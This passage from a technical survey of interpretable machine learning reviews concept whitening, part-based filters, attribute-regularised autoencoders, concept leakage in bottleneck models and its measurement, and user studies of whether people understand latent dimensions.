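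Chen and colleagues also measured the similarity between pictures by the cosine of the angle between their codes. They divided the similarity between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network, so pictures of different concepts had codes almost as similar as pictures of the same concept. It was 0.85 in a network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts, and 0.35 with concept whitening. This shows that being able to classify concepts does not by itself put them in separate directions. But whitening removes shared directions by design, so the purity scores are better evidence that each axis stands for its assigned concept.

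In the second layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on this axis than on the "bed" axis, and the order was reversed in deeper layers. An early axis therefore shows what the network can detect at that stage, but its name is misleading if taken literally. The feature it appears to detect also depends on how the analyst reduces a channel's activation map to one number. With one calculation, the early "bed" axis responded to warm colours, and with another it seemed to respond to boundaries between colours.

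Chen and colleagues tested whether the classifier used an axis by shuffling its values between pictures and measuring how much the loss increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the classifier worse at recognising airfields but not bedrooms. On pictures of skin lesions, the "age under 20" axis made no difference to the diagnosis, while "size at least 10 mm" mattered more than most of the 512 axes. The most important axis was an unnamed one that seemed to respond to the lesion's border, which doctors also consider important but nobody had labelled. A few named axes can therefore be pure and useful even when much of the prediction depends on unnamed ones.

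### Airplanes and sky

Whitening removes correlation between axes even when their concepts are correlated. Suppose 10 per cent of the pictures show an airplane, 40 per cent show sky, and every airplane has sky behind it. Two perfect axes, each equal to 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise, would have a correlation of 0.41. Whitening forces this correlation to zero, so at least one axis cannot match its concept exactly.

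In the two-channel example, let the whitened average be (2, −1) for airplanes, as before, and (2, 1) for pictures of sky. These directions are only 53 degrees apart, but the axes must be perpendicular. With the best choice of perpendicular axes, airplanes average 2.12 on their own axis and 0.71 on the sky axis, and pictures of sky average 0.71 on the airplane axis. Chen and colleagues may have seen a similar effect. As they moved the whitened layer deeper into the network, a picture of a sunset rose in the ranking for "airplane", and they suggest that the network was using sky to detect airplanes.

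They propose sorting the concepts into unrelated topics and requiring zero correlation only between topics. "Airplane" and "sky" could then share a block of correlated axes. This would allow axes that represent their concepts more faithfully, but the designer would have to know in advance which concepts belong together.

Zero correlation is weaker than independence, as with the covariance penalty of DIP-VAE. Correlation is an average over the whole dataset, so a layer can count as white even if two of its axes rise together in outdoor scenes and move in opposite directions indoors.

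### Filters for object parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to give each filter one meaning without concept labels. They assumed that a filter for an object part, such as a cat's head, should respond at one place in a picture of that animal and nowhere in pictures of other animals. They reasoned that a filter that responds in many places is more likely to detect a texture.

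A filter produces a map of n by n activations. Zhang and colleagues made one template for each of the n² positions where the part might be, plus a negative template for pictures without it. With d for the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the chosen position, and τ for a small positive constant, the entries are

positive template: τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1); negative template: −τ everywhere.

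In an 8-by-8 map, the positive template has the value τ at its centre, τ/2 one step away, 0 two steps away, and −τ four or more steps away. The fit between a map and a template is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A map with a single activation of 1, at the template's centre, has a fit of τ. Adding a second activation of 1 four or more steps away reduces the fit to 0.

The *filter loss* is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, so it is low when each map clearly fits only one template. Training assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, then pushes its maps towards a positive template on images of that category and towards the negative template on all other images. During classification, the network also multiplies each map by the positive template that fits it best, which removes activations far from the peak.

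Zhang and colleagues tested each filter by finding the labelled part it matched most often, where a match meant an overlap above 0.2. On six kinds of animal, the average match rate rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16. Some of this gain may come from multiplying the maps by a template, since they measured the maps after that step. Their second test avoids most of this problem because it uses only the position of each map's peak. If a filter always responds to the same part, the distance from its peak to landmarks such as the head should vary little. On 30 kinds of animal, this variation fell from 0.144 to 0.085 of the picture's diagonal in VGG-16.

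The filter loss's effect on accuracy depended on the task. It reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 98.7 to 95.4 per cent in separating one animal from everything else, but raised VGG-M's accuracy from 81.9 to 88.0 per cent in distinguishing six animals.

The loss guides each filter to a consistent part, but a person still has to look at the pictures to decide what the part is. It also does not produce a full set of parts. Most of the filters that Zhang and colleagues display respond to heads, and Saralajew and colleagues found that the evidence for wings and tails also came from heads. Both methods reward whatever best separates the categories. The filter loss is also poorly suited to concepts that repeat across an object, such as a zebra's stripes, or that several animals share.

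### A latent dimension that follows a measurement

Many medical concepts are quantities, such as the volume of a heart chamber. A designer can require one latent dimension of a variational autoencoder to increase with such an attribute. *GLSR-VAE* was an early version of this idea in 2017, and Pati and Lerch later proposed a loss that depends only on the order of the values. Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022) use it in *Attri-VAE*. For every pair of examples i and j in a batch, it compares the difference in the latent dimension with the sign of the difference in the attribute a:

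L_attr = average over pairs of |tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sign(aᵢ − aⱼ)|

Suppose δ = 10 and patient i has the larger heart chamber, so the sign is 1. If zᵢ exceeds zⱼ by 0.1, the first term is 0.76 and the error is 0.24. If the gap is 0.3, the error is below 0.01. If zᵢ is instead 0.3 below zⱼ, the error is almost 2. The loss therefore trains the dimension to rank the patients correctly, but not to equal the volume. The full training loss is the β-VAE loss plus γ times this one.

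Cetin and colleagues applied it to three-dimensional heart scans of healthy people and of patients who had had a heart attack. They gave clinical data, shape measurements and texture statistics their own dimensions, and used a small classifier to predict disease from the whole code. A doctor can adjust one dimension and see how the decoded heart changes. Cetin and colleagues report a better balance of reconstruction, disentanglement and interpretability than earlier autoencoders achieved. Other researchers used the same loss to make heart outlines consistent over time in ultrasound videos.

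The loss makes a dimension follow its attribute, but doesn't stop other dimensions from following it too. The β-VAE penalty also favours independent dimensions, even when the attributes are related. For example, the volume and largest diameter of a heart chamber usually increase together, so dimensions that represent them correctly should be correlated. Changing one and holding the other fixed may require the decoder to produce a heart unlike any in the data.

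Even a single attribute can conflict with the prior. Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini (2025), in *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions*, studied this in short melodies, with attributes such as *contour*, the average size of the steps between notes. Contour has a skewed distribution, but the KL term pulls every latent dimension towards a Gaussian. They compared the ranking loss with a simpler one that penalises the distance between the dimension and the standardised attribute. Their own version first applies a power transform,

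T(a) = [(a + s)^p − 1] / p, or log(a + s) if p = 0,

with s and p chosen to make the attribute as close to Gaussian as possible. The table gives the results for contour. "Control" is the rank correlation between the latent dimension and the contour of the generated melody, and "overlap" is the area that the dimension's distribution shares with the prior. Both are at best 1.

| Loss | Control, γ = 0.001 | Overlap, γ = 0.001 | Control, γ = 1 | Overlap, γ = 1 |
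|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Ranking | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Distance after power transform | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

All three methods give reliable control only with a strong penalty. Under that penalty, only the power transform keeps the dimension close to the prior, so that sampling ordinary values produces ordinary melodies. The pattern was the same for rhythm complexity and pitch range. Because Pettenò and colleagues measured the attribute in the generated melody, these results are good evidence that the output depends on the dimension. They did not report whether changing the dimension also altered the other attributes.

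### Labelled and unlabelled methods compared

Labels are expensive, so it is useful to know how much they improve on what a method can learn without them. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* compares a labelled method with a weakly labelled one on dSprites and coloured 3D shapes. The labelled method was a bottleneck model with a separate output for each concept. The weakly labelled method was the autoencoder that learns from pairs of images, with a probe to read out the concepts.

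Both models needed labels for almost 40 per cent of the training images to predict the concepts with more than 60 per cent accuracy, although the bottleneck model made better use of its labels overall. This is far more than the 100 labels Träuble and colleagues used to reduce the entanglement of two factors. Their autoencoder probably needed fewer because it had already learned from the whole dataset without labels, whereas in this comparison the training set apparently shrank along with the labels.

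A third method used only 500 labelled images to fit a probe to the hidden layers of a network trained on another task. The probe recovered a concept well only if that task required the concept. It could identify the shape in a dSprites image when the network had been trained to name the shape, but its accuracy fell when the network had been trained only to say whether the shape was a heart, presumably because that training did not require the network to distinguish squares from ellipses.

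The methods also differed in how sensitive they were to the amount a concept changes the image. When objects moved across most of the picture, the autoencoder learned their position and did much worse on the other concepts, though the drop was smaller when the objects moved less. The choice of colours also mattered, since green and purple differ more than green and turquoise. The bottleneck model was much less affected. The autoencoder's sensitivity agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' finding that a β-VAE separates factors by their variance, and the comparison is a strong argument for using labels when an important concept is visually subtle.

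### Building a concept from several dimensions

All the methods so far assign each concept to one unit. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue in *CoLiDR* that this confuses concepts with factors. "Black hair" and "blonde hair" are different concepts, but pictures of them can show the same hairstyle, and beards can also be black. If every concept must be an independent factor, the model cannot represent what the concepts have in common.

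CoLiDR therefore learns latent dimensions with a β-VAE and then combines them into concepts. Each dimension z_j passes through its own small network a_j, and a concept is a weighted sum of the results:

concept i = Σ_j w_ij × a_j(z_j), plus a constant.

A penalty on the size of the a_j(z_j) encourages the model to use few dimensions. A second set of networks reconstructs the latent dimensions from the concepts, which limits how much information the concepts lose. The prediction is a linear function of the labelled concepts.

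On photographs of celebrities, CoLiDR was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model, at 82.8 per cent. On photographs of animals it was slightly worse, with a task accuracy of 52.1 per cent against 53.1 and a concept error of 36 per cent against 33. Sinha and colleagues used heatmaps to check whether the models' predictions depended on the right part of a face. CoLiDR's heatmaps for the two most important dimensions of each concept had an average overlap of 0.63 with the reference regions, compared with 0.24 for the bottleneck model. This suggests that CoLiDR relies less on unrelated parts of the picture.

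It is less clear that disentanglement is responsible. Replacing the β-VAE with an ordinary variational autoencoder changed task accuracy by less than one percentage point on all four datasets. The model for the photographs also had 512 latent dimensions, and there were no true factors to compare them with. A concept made from several dimensions is easier to understand only if a person can understand each dimension.

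## Concept leakage, or what a unit carries beyond its name

*Concept leakage* occurs when a concept unit carries information beyond its named concept and the model uses that information. For example, the knee model of Koh and colleagues graded less accurately when given the true concepts than when using its own concept scores.

Suppose a bottleneck model is trained to distinguish two species of bird, and one of its units stands for "has wings". Every bird in the data has wings, so the correct value is always 1 and doesn't help identify the species. In joint training, however, the species loss can push the unit's score to about 0.62 for one species and 0.71 for the other. Both scores count as "yes", so the unit's concept accuracy is 100 per cent, yet the final layer can use the difference between them to identify the species. A user would interpret 0.71 as mild confidence that the bird has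 wings. If the user corrected the score to 1, the final layer would lose this information about the species and receive a value that never occurred in training.

### Leakage without joint training

Training the concept units first, without reference to the task, is not enough to prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a classifier given the true values could only guess. A classifier given the predicted probabilities was right 69 per cent of the time.

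This happens because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and this distance varies systematically among the other digits. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues then tried meaningless concepts. Each one split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 into two groups with a random plane through the space of pixel values. The table shows how often a classifier correctly labelled digits as odd or even when it received the true yes-or-no concept values ("hard") or the predicted probabilities ("soft").

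| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99 per cent accuracy, so a hundred soft scores preserve most of the useful information. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task.

Hard values reduce the problem. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding the scores of uninformative concepts to 0 or 1 brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent. But a hundred meaningless hard values still gave 78 per cent accuracy. Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition, since each value carries no more information than its own label, and the labels describe the image only in combination.

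Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and jointly trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had units for the signs of only the first two numbers. Knowing just those signs allows at most 75 per cent accuracy, because they agree and determine the answer only half the time, and otherwise the answer depends on the third number. The model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, so its two units must have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit did not help, because it did not reliably learn the missing concept and the two named units still carried information about it.

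### Why decorrelation does not stop leakage

Penalising the correlation between units does not always prevent them from carrying one another's concepts. Let A and B be independent concepts with values of +1 or −1, and let B be positive as often as it is negative. Suppose unit 1 equals A, and unit 2 equals B × (1 + A/2). Unit 2 always has the right sign for B, but its size is 1.5 when A is +1 and 0.5 when A is −1, so its size also gives the exact value of A. The correlation between the units is still zero, because the positive and negative values of B cancel, so a covariance penalty on this pair would already be zero.

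A penalty on all dependence between units would detect this, and Mahinpei and colleagues recommend one if the concepts are independent. It would still not detect the "has wings" leak, which is a relation between one unit and the task.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which removes correlation by design. They trained a network to classify digits from 1 to 6 as below 4 or not, and aligned two of its eight channels with "is a 1" and "is a 2". Most runs failed to align both, but the researchers examined one that passed the usual checks, with little correlation between channels and an AUC above 0.9 for both concepts. A second network, given the whole activation map of any single channel, could still detect ones, twos or threes with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 83 per cent for always predicting "no". The usual checks miss this because they reduce each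 map to one number. However, the original network's final layer also received only one average per channel, so the test shows that the maps contained the information but not that the prediction used it.

### Leakage as a failure on unfamiliar inputs

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) explains the odd-or-even result differently. In its version of the experiment, the concept units learn from fours and fives only and then receive all the other digits. Training does not determine how the units should respond to those digits, and more labelled fours and fives would not change that. On this view, leakage is a failure on inputs outside the training distribution, and the remedy is to recognise such inputs and discard their concept scores.

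A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder with two sets of latent dimensions. It predicts the answer from the labelled concept dimensions and uses the others only to reconstruct the image. Its prior has a separate Gaussian for each class. The model rejects an image if its latent code is too far from the centre of every class or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Marconato and colleagues set these limits so that the model accepts about 95 per cent of the training images.

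Leakage here is 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In the second test below, position hardly varied in the training images but determined the answer in the test images.

| Model | Odd or even digits | Position in dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

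The whole improvement comes from the rejection step, which in these tests replaced the model's answer with a random guess. Rejection is a sensible safeguard against unfamiliar inputs, but it does not make the units any purer. Leakage also occurs when the training and test data are alike, as in the three-number experiment and the "has wings" example, and rejection does not help there.

### Purity when concepts are correlated

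Detecting leakage requires a standard for how much information about other concepts a unit may carry. Some disentanglement scores are lower even for a perfect code when its concepts are correlated, as in the example of the fruit images. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, therefore compare how well each unit predicts the other concepts with how well its own true label predicts them. If a bird's true wing colour predicts its tail colour with an AUC of 0.8, the unit for wing colour may do so too, and only a departure from 0.8 counts as impurity.

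For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict concept j from unit i, and enter its AUC in a matrix π(ĉ). They then do the same with the true labels to get π(c). The *oracle impurity score* for k concepts is

OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ) − π(c)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their *niche impurity score* looks for information spread over several units. It sets aside the units most correlated with a concept and measures how well the rest predict it.

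They compared these scores with the usual ones on two artificial codes for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure code, each unit had a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the impure code, they divided each range into 16 slots and used the choice of slot to record the other four concepts, so every unit encoded all five. The OIS rose from 4.7 per cent for the pure code to 22.6 per cent for the impure one. The usual scores barely reflected the extra information. DCI disentanglement fell from 99.99 to 99.50 per cent, and the mutual information gap stayed at 99.93 per cent.

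Two bottleneck models trained on dSprites had similar accuracy, but correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the purer model and harmed the other. Concept whitening uses concept labels, yet its units were at least as impure, measured by the OIS, as those of methods trained without such labels.

### Measuring leakage about the task and about other concepts

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports three faults in the OIS. The score is well above zero even for independently trained models with hard concepts, which have no leakage by construction. It also varies widely between runs on the same model, because each run trains new networks. Finally, it does not measure leakage of task information, which is usually the more important kind.

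Parisini and colleagues propose two scores based on mutual information. The *concepts-task leakage* of concept i is the extra information about the answer y that the predicted score ĉᵢ carries compared with the true value cᵢ:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The *interconcept leakage* of a pair is the extra information that their two scores share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

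A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL the average over pairs of concepts. Negative differences count as zero, because a unit that carries less information than its label has learned the concept badly, which is a different fault from leakage.

In the "has wings" example with two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label carries no information about the species and the score carries the full bit, so CTL is 1, the maximum. For the two uncorrelated units above, the true concepts share no information, but the units share 1 bit. The units' entropies are 1 and 2 bits, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

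To test whether CTL and ICL predict how a model responds to a user's corrections, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of the model's concept predictions with the true values. They then subtracted the resulting task accuracy from that of a classifier trained directly on the true concepts. This shortfall is zero if the final layer uses the concepts properly. Before this replacement, two models of coloured 3D shapes both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. The one trained with λ = 0.1 had no shortfall, while the one trained with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Their original accuracy did not distinguish the two models, but CTL and ICL were both clearly higher for the second.

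The table gives the correlation between each score and the shortfall across models with different values of λ. Some models used probabilities as concept scores, and the others used *logits*, which have no upper or lower limit.

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
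| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated significantly with the shortfall on all eight datasets. The correlation was weakest on the medical images, at 0.49, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. On the birds and skin lesions, λ ranged from 0.001 to 10, which produced some very leaky models, so the scores may be less useful for choosing between models that a careful designer would consider.

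### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to test four possible causes.

The first is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but never reached zero. Above about λ = 10, some models failed to learn the task, and leakage rose again on the 3D shapes.

The second is a representation that holds more information than the labels. Even at their best setting, logits leaked more than probabilities, although the true concepts were all yes-or-no.

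The third is an incomplete list of concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The fourth is a final layer too simple for the task, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer cannot compute this from the true values, but it can if the scores leak. For example, each unit could give 0.9 if only its own concept is present, 0.6 if both are, 0.4 if only the other is, and 0.1 if neither is. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1.3 if one concept is present, 1.2 if both are, and 0.2 if neither is. A linear layer with a threshold of 1.25 then always gives the right answer. Designers often choose a linear layer because its weights are easy to read, but this can make the scores harder to interpret.

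### Concept embedding models

A design from 2022, the *concept embedding model*, gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. From the image, the network computes a vector v₊ for "present", a vector v₋ for "absent" and a probability ĉ. The final layer receives the mixture

ĉ × v₊ + (1 − ĉ) × v₋.

Correcting the concept to "present" sets ĉ to 1, so only v₊ remains. Training includes random corrections like this so that the model learns to respond to them.

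These models are often nearly as accurate as unconstrained networks. But the concept loss applies only to ĉ, so the vectors can carry any amount of other information. If both vectors for "has wings" encode the species, the final layer can use that information whichever vector a correction selects. Parisini and colleagues found that task accuracy rose with the information the vectors carried about the answer and was unrelated to concept accuracy. Similarly, in earlier tests on birds, removing up to 90 per cent of the labelled concepts left task accuracy essentially unchanged.

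Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others. Some of the extra information about other concepts may be legitimate where the concepts are correlated, because the measure used for vectors does not subtract the information that the true labels share. On two of the five datasets, Parisini and colleagues also found *alignment leakage*, where the vector that matched the true state of the concept carried more information about the answer than its partner. A correction always selects the matching vector, so it can improve the prediction without the model using the concept as intended. Good performance after corrections is therefore not evidence that an embedding model is free of leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that embedding models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck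 models.

A low leakage score can also mislead, because the score is informative only if the model makes its prediction through its concept units. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs with one training run each. The embedding model had a CTL of 0.098 and an ordinary bottleneck model had 0.052. An energy-based model had only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

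### Designing a model with less leakage

The advice of Parisini and colleagues follows from the causes:

1. Train several classifiers on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If even a flexible classifier does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete.
2. Choose a final layer that can express the relation between the concepts and the answer.
3. Represent each concept no more richly than its labels do. For yes-or-no concepts, use hard values or probabilities.
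4. With probabilities, choose λ from the range where CTL and ICL are lowest.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so accuracy above chance reveals leakage.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if its list of concepts is incomplete and nobody can supply more labels. This standard is demanding because few real tasks come with a complete list.

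### Is leakage the price of an incomplete list?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary for this reason. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A *hybrid* model with the same 22 units plus 500 unlabelled ones identified 73.3 per cent, and its concept scores were almost as accurate.

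The 500 extra units are a *side channel*, a route by which information reaches the final layer without passing through the named concepts. Under ordinary joint training, correcting the concepts in such a model helped little. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added an *intervention loss*, the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value, and corrections then improved the predictions. With this loss, the final layer also used the concepts much as the bottleneck model did. Of the five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 belonged to the same concepts in both models, compared with 2.0 without the intervention loss.

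Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the side channel holds the information about the answer that the concepts lack. *Localisation* means that the information about each concept is in the part of the code that a correction changes.

This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to interpret the model. The 22 names may be correct, but much of the prediction comes from 500 unnamed units, so step 5 of the claim holds only in part. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a model restricted to an incomplete list also gives only a partial explanation. Such a model does only partly explain the bird's species, but if its 22 scores do not leak, they fully account for its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

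Other side channels have had mixed results. Mahinpei and colleagues' spare unit did not absorb the missing concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a stricter design from 2022, in which the side channel carries only hard values and a separate mechanism models the correlations between concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that such channels improve accuracy but make the model less interpretable and corrections less useful.

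Benign leakage does not guarantee safe corrections either. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The answer is C + 10U, where C is a named concept, U is a missing one, and both are 0 or 1. The side channel records only whether the predicted C and the true U differ, and the final layer combines this with the predicted C to compute U. Suppose both concepts are 1, so the answer is 11, but the model predicts C = 0. The side channel records "differ", the final layer computes U = 1, and the output is 10. If a user corrects C to 1, the side channel still records "differ", so the final layer computes U = 0 and the output falls to 1. The correction has increased the error from 1 to 10. Yet localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency comes as close to holding as one likes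 if the model mispredicts C rarely enough.

A trained network need not store information in such an awkward way, so Verghese and colleagues also tested hybrid models on birds, using sets of 50 concepts. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss, but in 91.2 per cent of the random orders they tried, the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty on any increase in loss from one correction to the next reduced this share to 51.4 per cent and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The increases are small, and the percentages count even the slightest one, but they matter in practice because a user will usually check only a few concepts.

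## Whether people recognise what a dimension stands for

A unit can carry exactly one factor and still be hard to name. Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, but hue, saturation and brightness describe it equally well. If the amounts run from 0 to 1, raising the blue in an orange, (1, 0.5, 0), to 0.5 turns it pink and changes both its hue and its saturation. Adding full blue turns yellow into white and black into blue. Most people would struggle to say what these changes have in common, but almost anyone would describe a fall in brightness as "darker". Similarly, an object's horizontal and vertical distances are easy to follow, but its angle from one corner is harder, because the same increase in angle moves the object more when it is farther from the corner.

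Disentanglement scores cannot show which code is easier to read, because they depend on a list of factors chosen in advance. If a benchmark listed red, green and blue as the factors, the first colour code would get a perfect score and the second would not. Step 4 of the claim, that people recognise what a dimension stands for, therefore needs a separate test.

### Matching a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a network and a person given the same image. The network encodes the image in latent dimensions, and the person describes it with their own concepts, which need not be the factors that generated the image. For example, biological processes determine how ripe an apple looks, but most people know little about these processes and talk about the apple's redness instead. Concepts also differ between people.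 A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

Marconato and colleagues imagine that the person has a knob for each of their concepts and can watch the latent dimensions. If turning the "size" knob moves dimension 3, the person can give that dimension the name "size". This works if the dimensions are *aligned* with the concepts, which requires two conditions:

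- A dimension does not change while its own concept stays fixed, whatever happens to the other concepts.
- As its concept increases, the dimension either always rises or always falls, on average over any noise.

Several dimensions may follow the same concept. Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment also requires the second condition, so a disentangled code may not be aligned.

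Suppose objects come in five sizes, and a dimension takes the values 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 for sizes 1 to 5. It encodes size fully and nothing else, so its mutual information gap can be perfect, as can its DCI score if the probe uses decision trees. But as the dimension rises from 1 to 5, the object's size goes from 3 to 5, 1, 4 and then 2. Someone watching might still recognise that the dimension stands for size, but could not guess what a higher value would do. The second condition therefore seems to matter more for predicting the effect of a change than for recognising the concept.

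The cosine and sine of an angle both fail the second condition, because each rises and falls as the angle increases. Marconato and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a block of dimensions stand for a block of concepts. A network that stores position as a distance and an angle can then be aligned with a person who thinks in horizontal and vertical distances, if the person can follow the conversion. People may be able to follow a rotation of the axes but not a smooth distortion of the whole plane. A block that mixed nose shape with sky colour would be confusing even if it lost no information. How easy a conversion is to follow depends on the person, so only user studies can measure it.

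### Concepts that affect one another

Heating metal changes its colour, and someone who knows this expects the "temperature" knob to move the network's colour dimension as well as its temperature dimension. An aligned code behaves this way without any special design, because hotter metal looks different and the network encodes the metal's appearance. Painting the metal would move only the colour dimension.

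The difficulty arises when the person changes the code instead of the metal. If the model has no link between the two dimensions, raising the temperature dimension leaves the colour dimension unchanged, and the code describes hot metal with the colour of cold metal. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the model must reproduce how the concepts affect one another, as well as being aligned. The dimensions of a β-VAE's prior are independent, so the prior contains no such links. The same problem could arise with the volume and diameter of a heart chamber.

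For concepts that do not affect one another, a DCI score with a linear probe tests both conditions at once. In the example of the five sizes, a linear probe would explain only 9 per cent of the variation in size. But the score would also penalise a dimension that followed the logarithm of size, which is harmless. Marconato and colleagues therefore prefer to test disentanglement first and then check for a consistent direction with a rank correlation. They know of no suitable score for concepts that depend on one another. All these tests need labels from the person who will use the model. The GlanceNet, an earlier design by Marconato and colleagues, instead aligns its units with the factors of the dataset.

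### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested directly whether people understand latent dimensions. Each participant saw a target image beside a second image, which they could change using one slider per latent dimension. The second image updated immediately, and the goal was to match the target as efficiently as possible. Someone who understands the sliders should be able to go straight to the right ones without experimenting.

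The experiment used two datasets with five factors each: dSprites and Sinelines. Sinelines is a set of graphs, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave, and its factors are the slope and height of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models with five dimensions each. One was a plain autoencoder, one was a variational autoencoder, and the "true" model had the real factors as its sliders. Participants had five targets per model and could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds. They rated difficulty from 1 to 7, where 7 is hardest.

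| Data and model | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap | Targets matched | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
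| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

Ranking the models by either disentanglement score gives the same order as ranking them by how well people recognised what the dimensions stand for. This is encouraging, but three models per dataset are too few to show how closely the scores predict people's success, and one of the three was disentangled by construction.

The two variational autoencoders have the same DCI disentanglement score, but people found the one for dSprites much harder to understand. In a think-aloud pilot study, one participant said it was confusing that two of the dSprites model's sliders moved the object diagonally. The Sinelines model had separate sliders for slope and height, and only the wave was hard to understand. The score is an average over dimensions, so it does not show whether the mixed factors are ones that people want to adjust separately.

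Ross and colleagues think people may have matched more targets with the true factors partly because random movements succeed more often when a model can produce fewer different images. But this cannot explain the Sinelines result, where the true model could reproduce every graph exactly and people still did best with it. Participants' descriptions are also consistent with real understanding. For example, one participant named all five true dSprites factors while matching the first target.

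### Success on handwritten digits

Handwritten digits have no list of true factors, so Ross and colleagues could not calculate disentanglement scores for them, but they could still test whether methods that do well on synthetic data also help people with real images. They tested 105 people, 15 on each of seven models, and gave each person seven targets to match. When the models had five latent dimensions, participants matched 38 per cent of the targets using a plain autoencoder, 40 per cent using a variational autoencoder, 51 per cent using InfoGAN and 62 per cent using a β-TCVAE. The best result, 73 per cent, came from a β-TCVAE with an extra dimension trained on digit labels.

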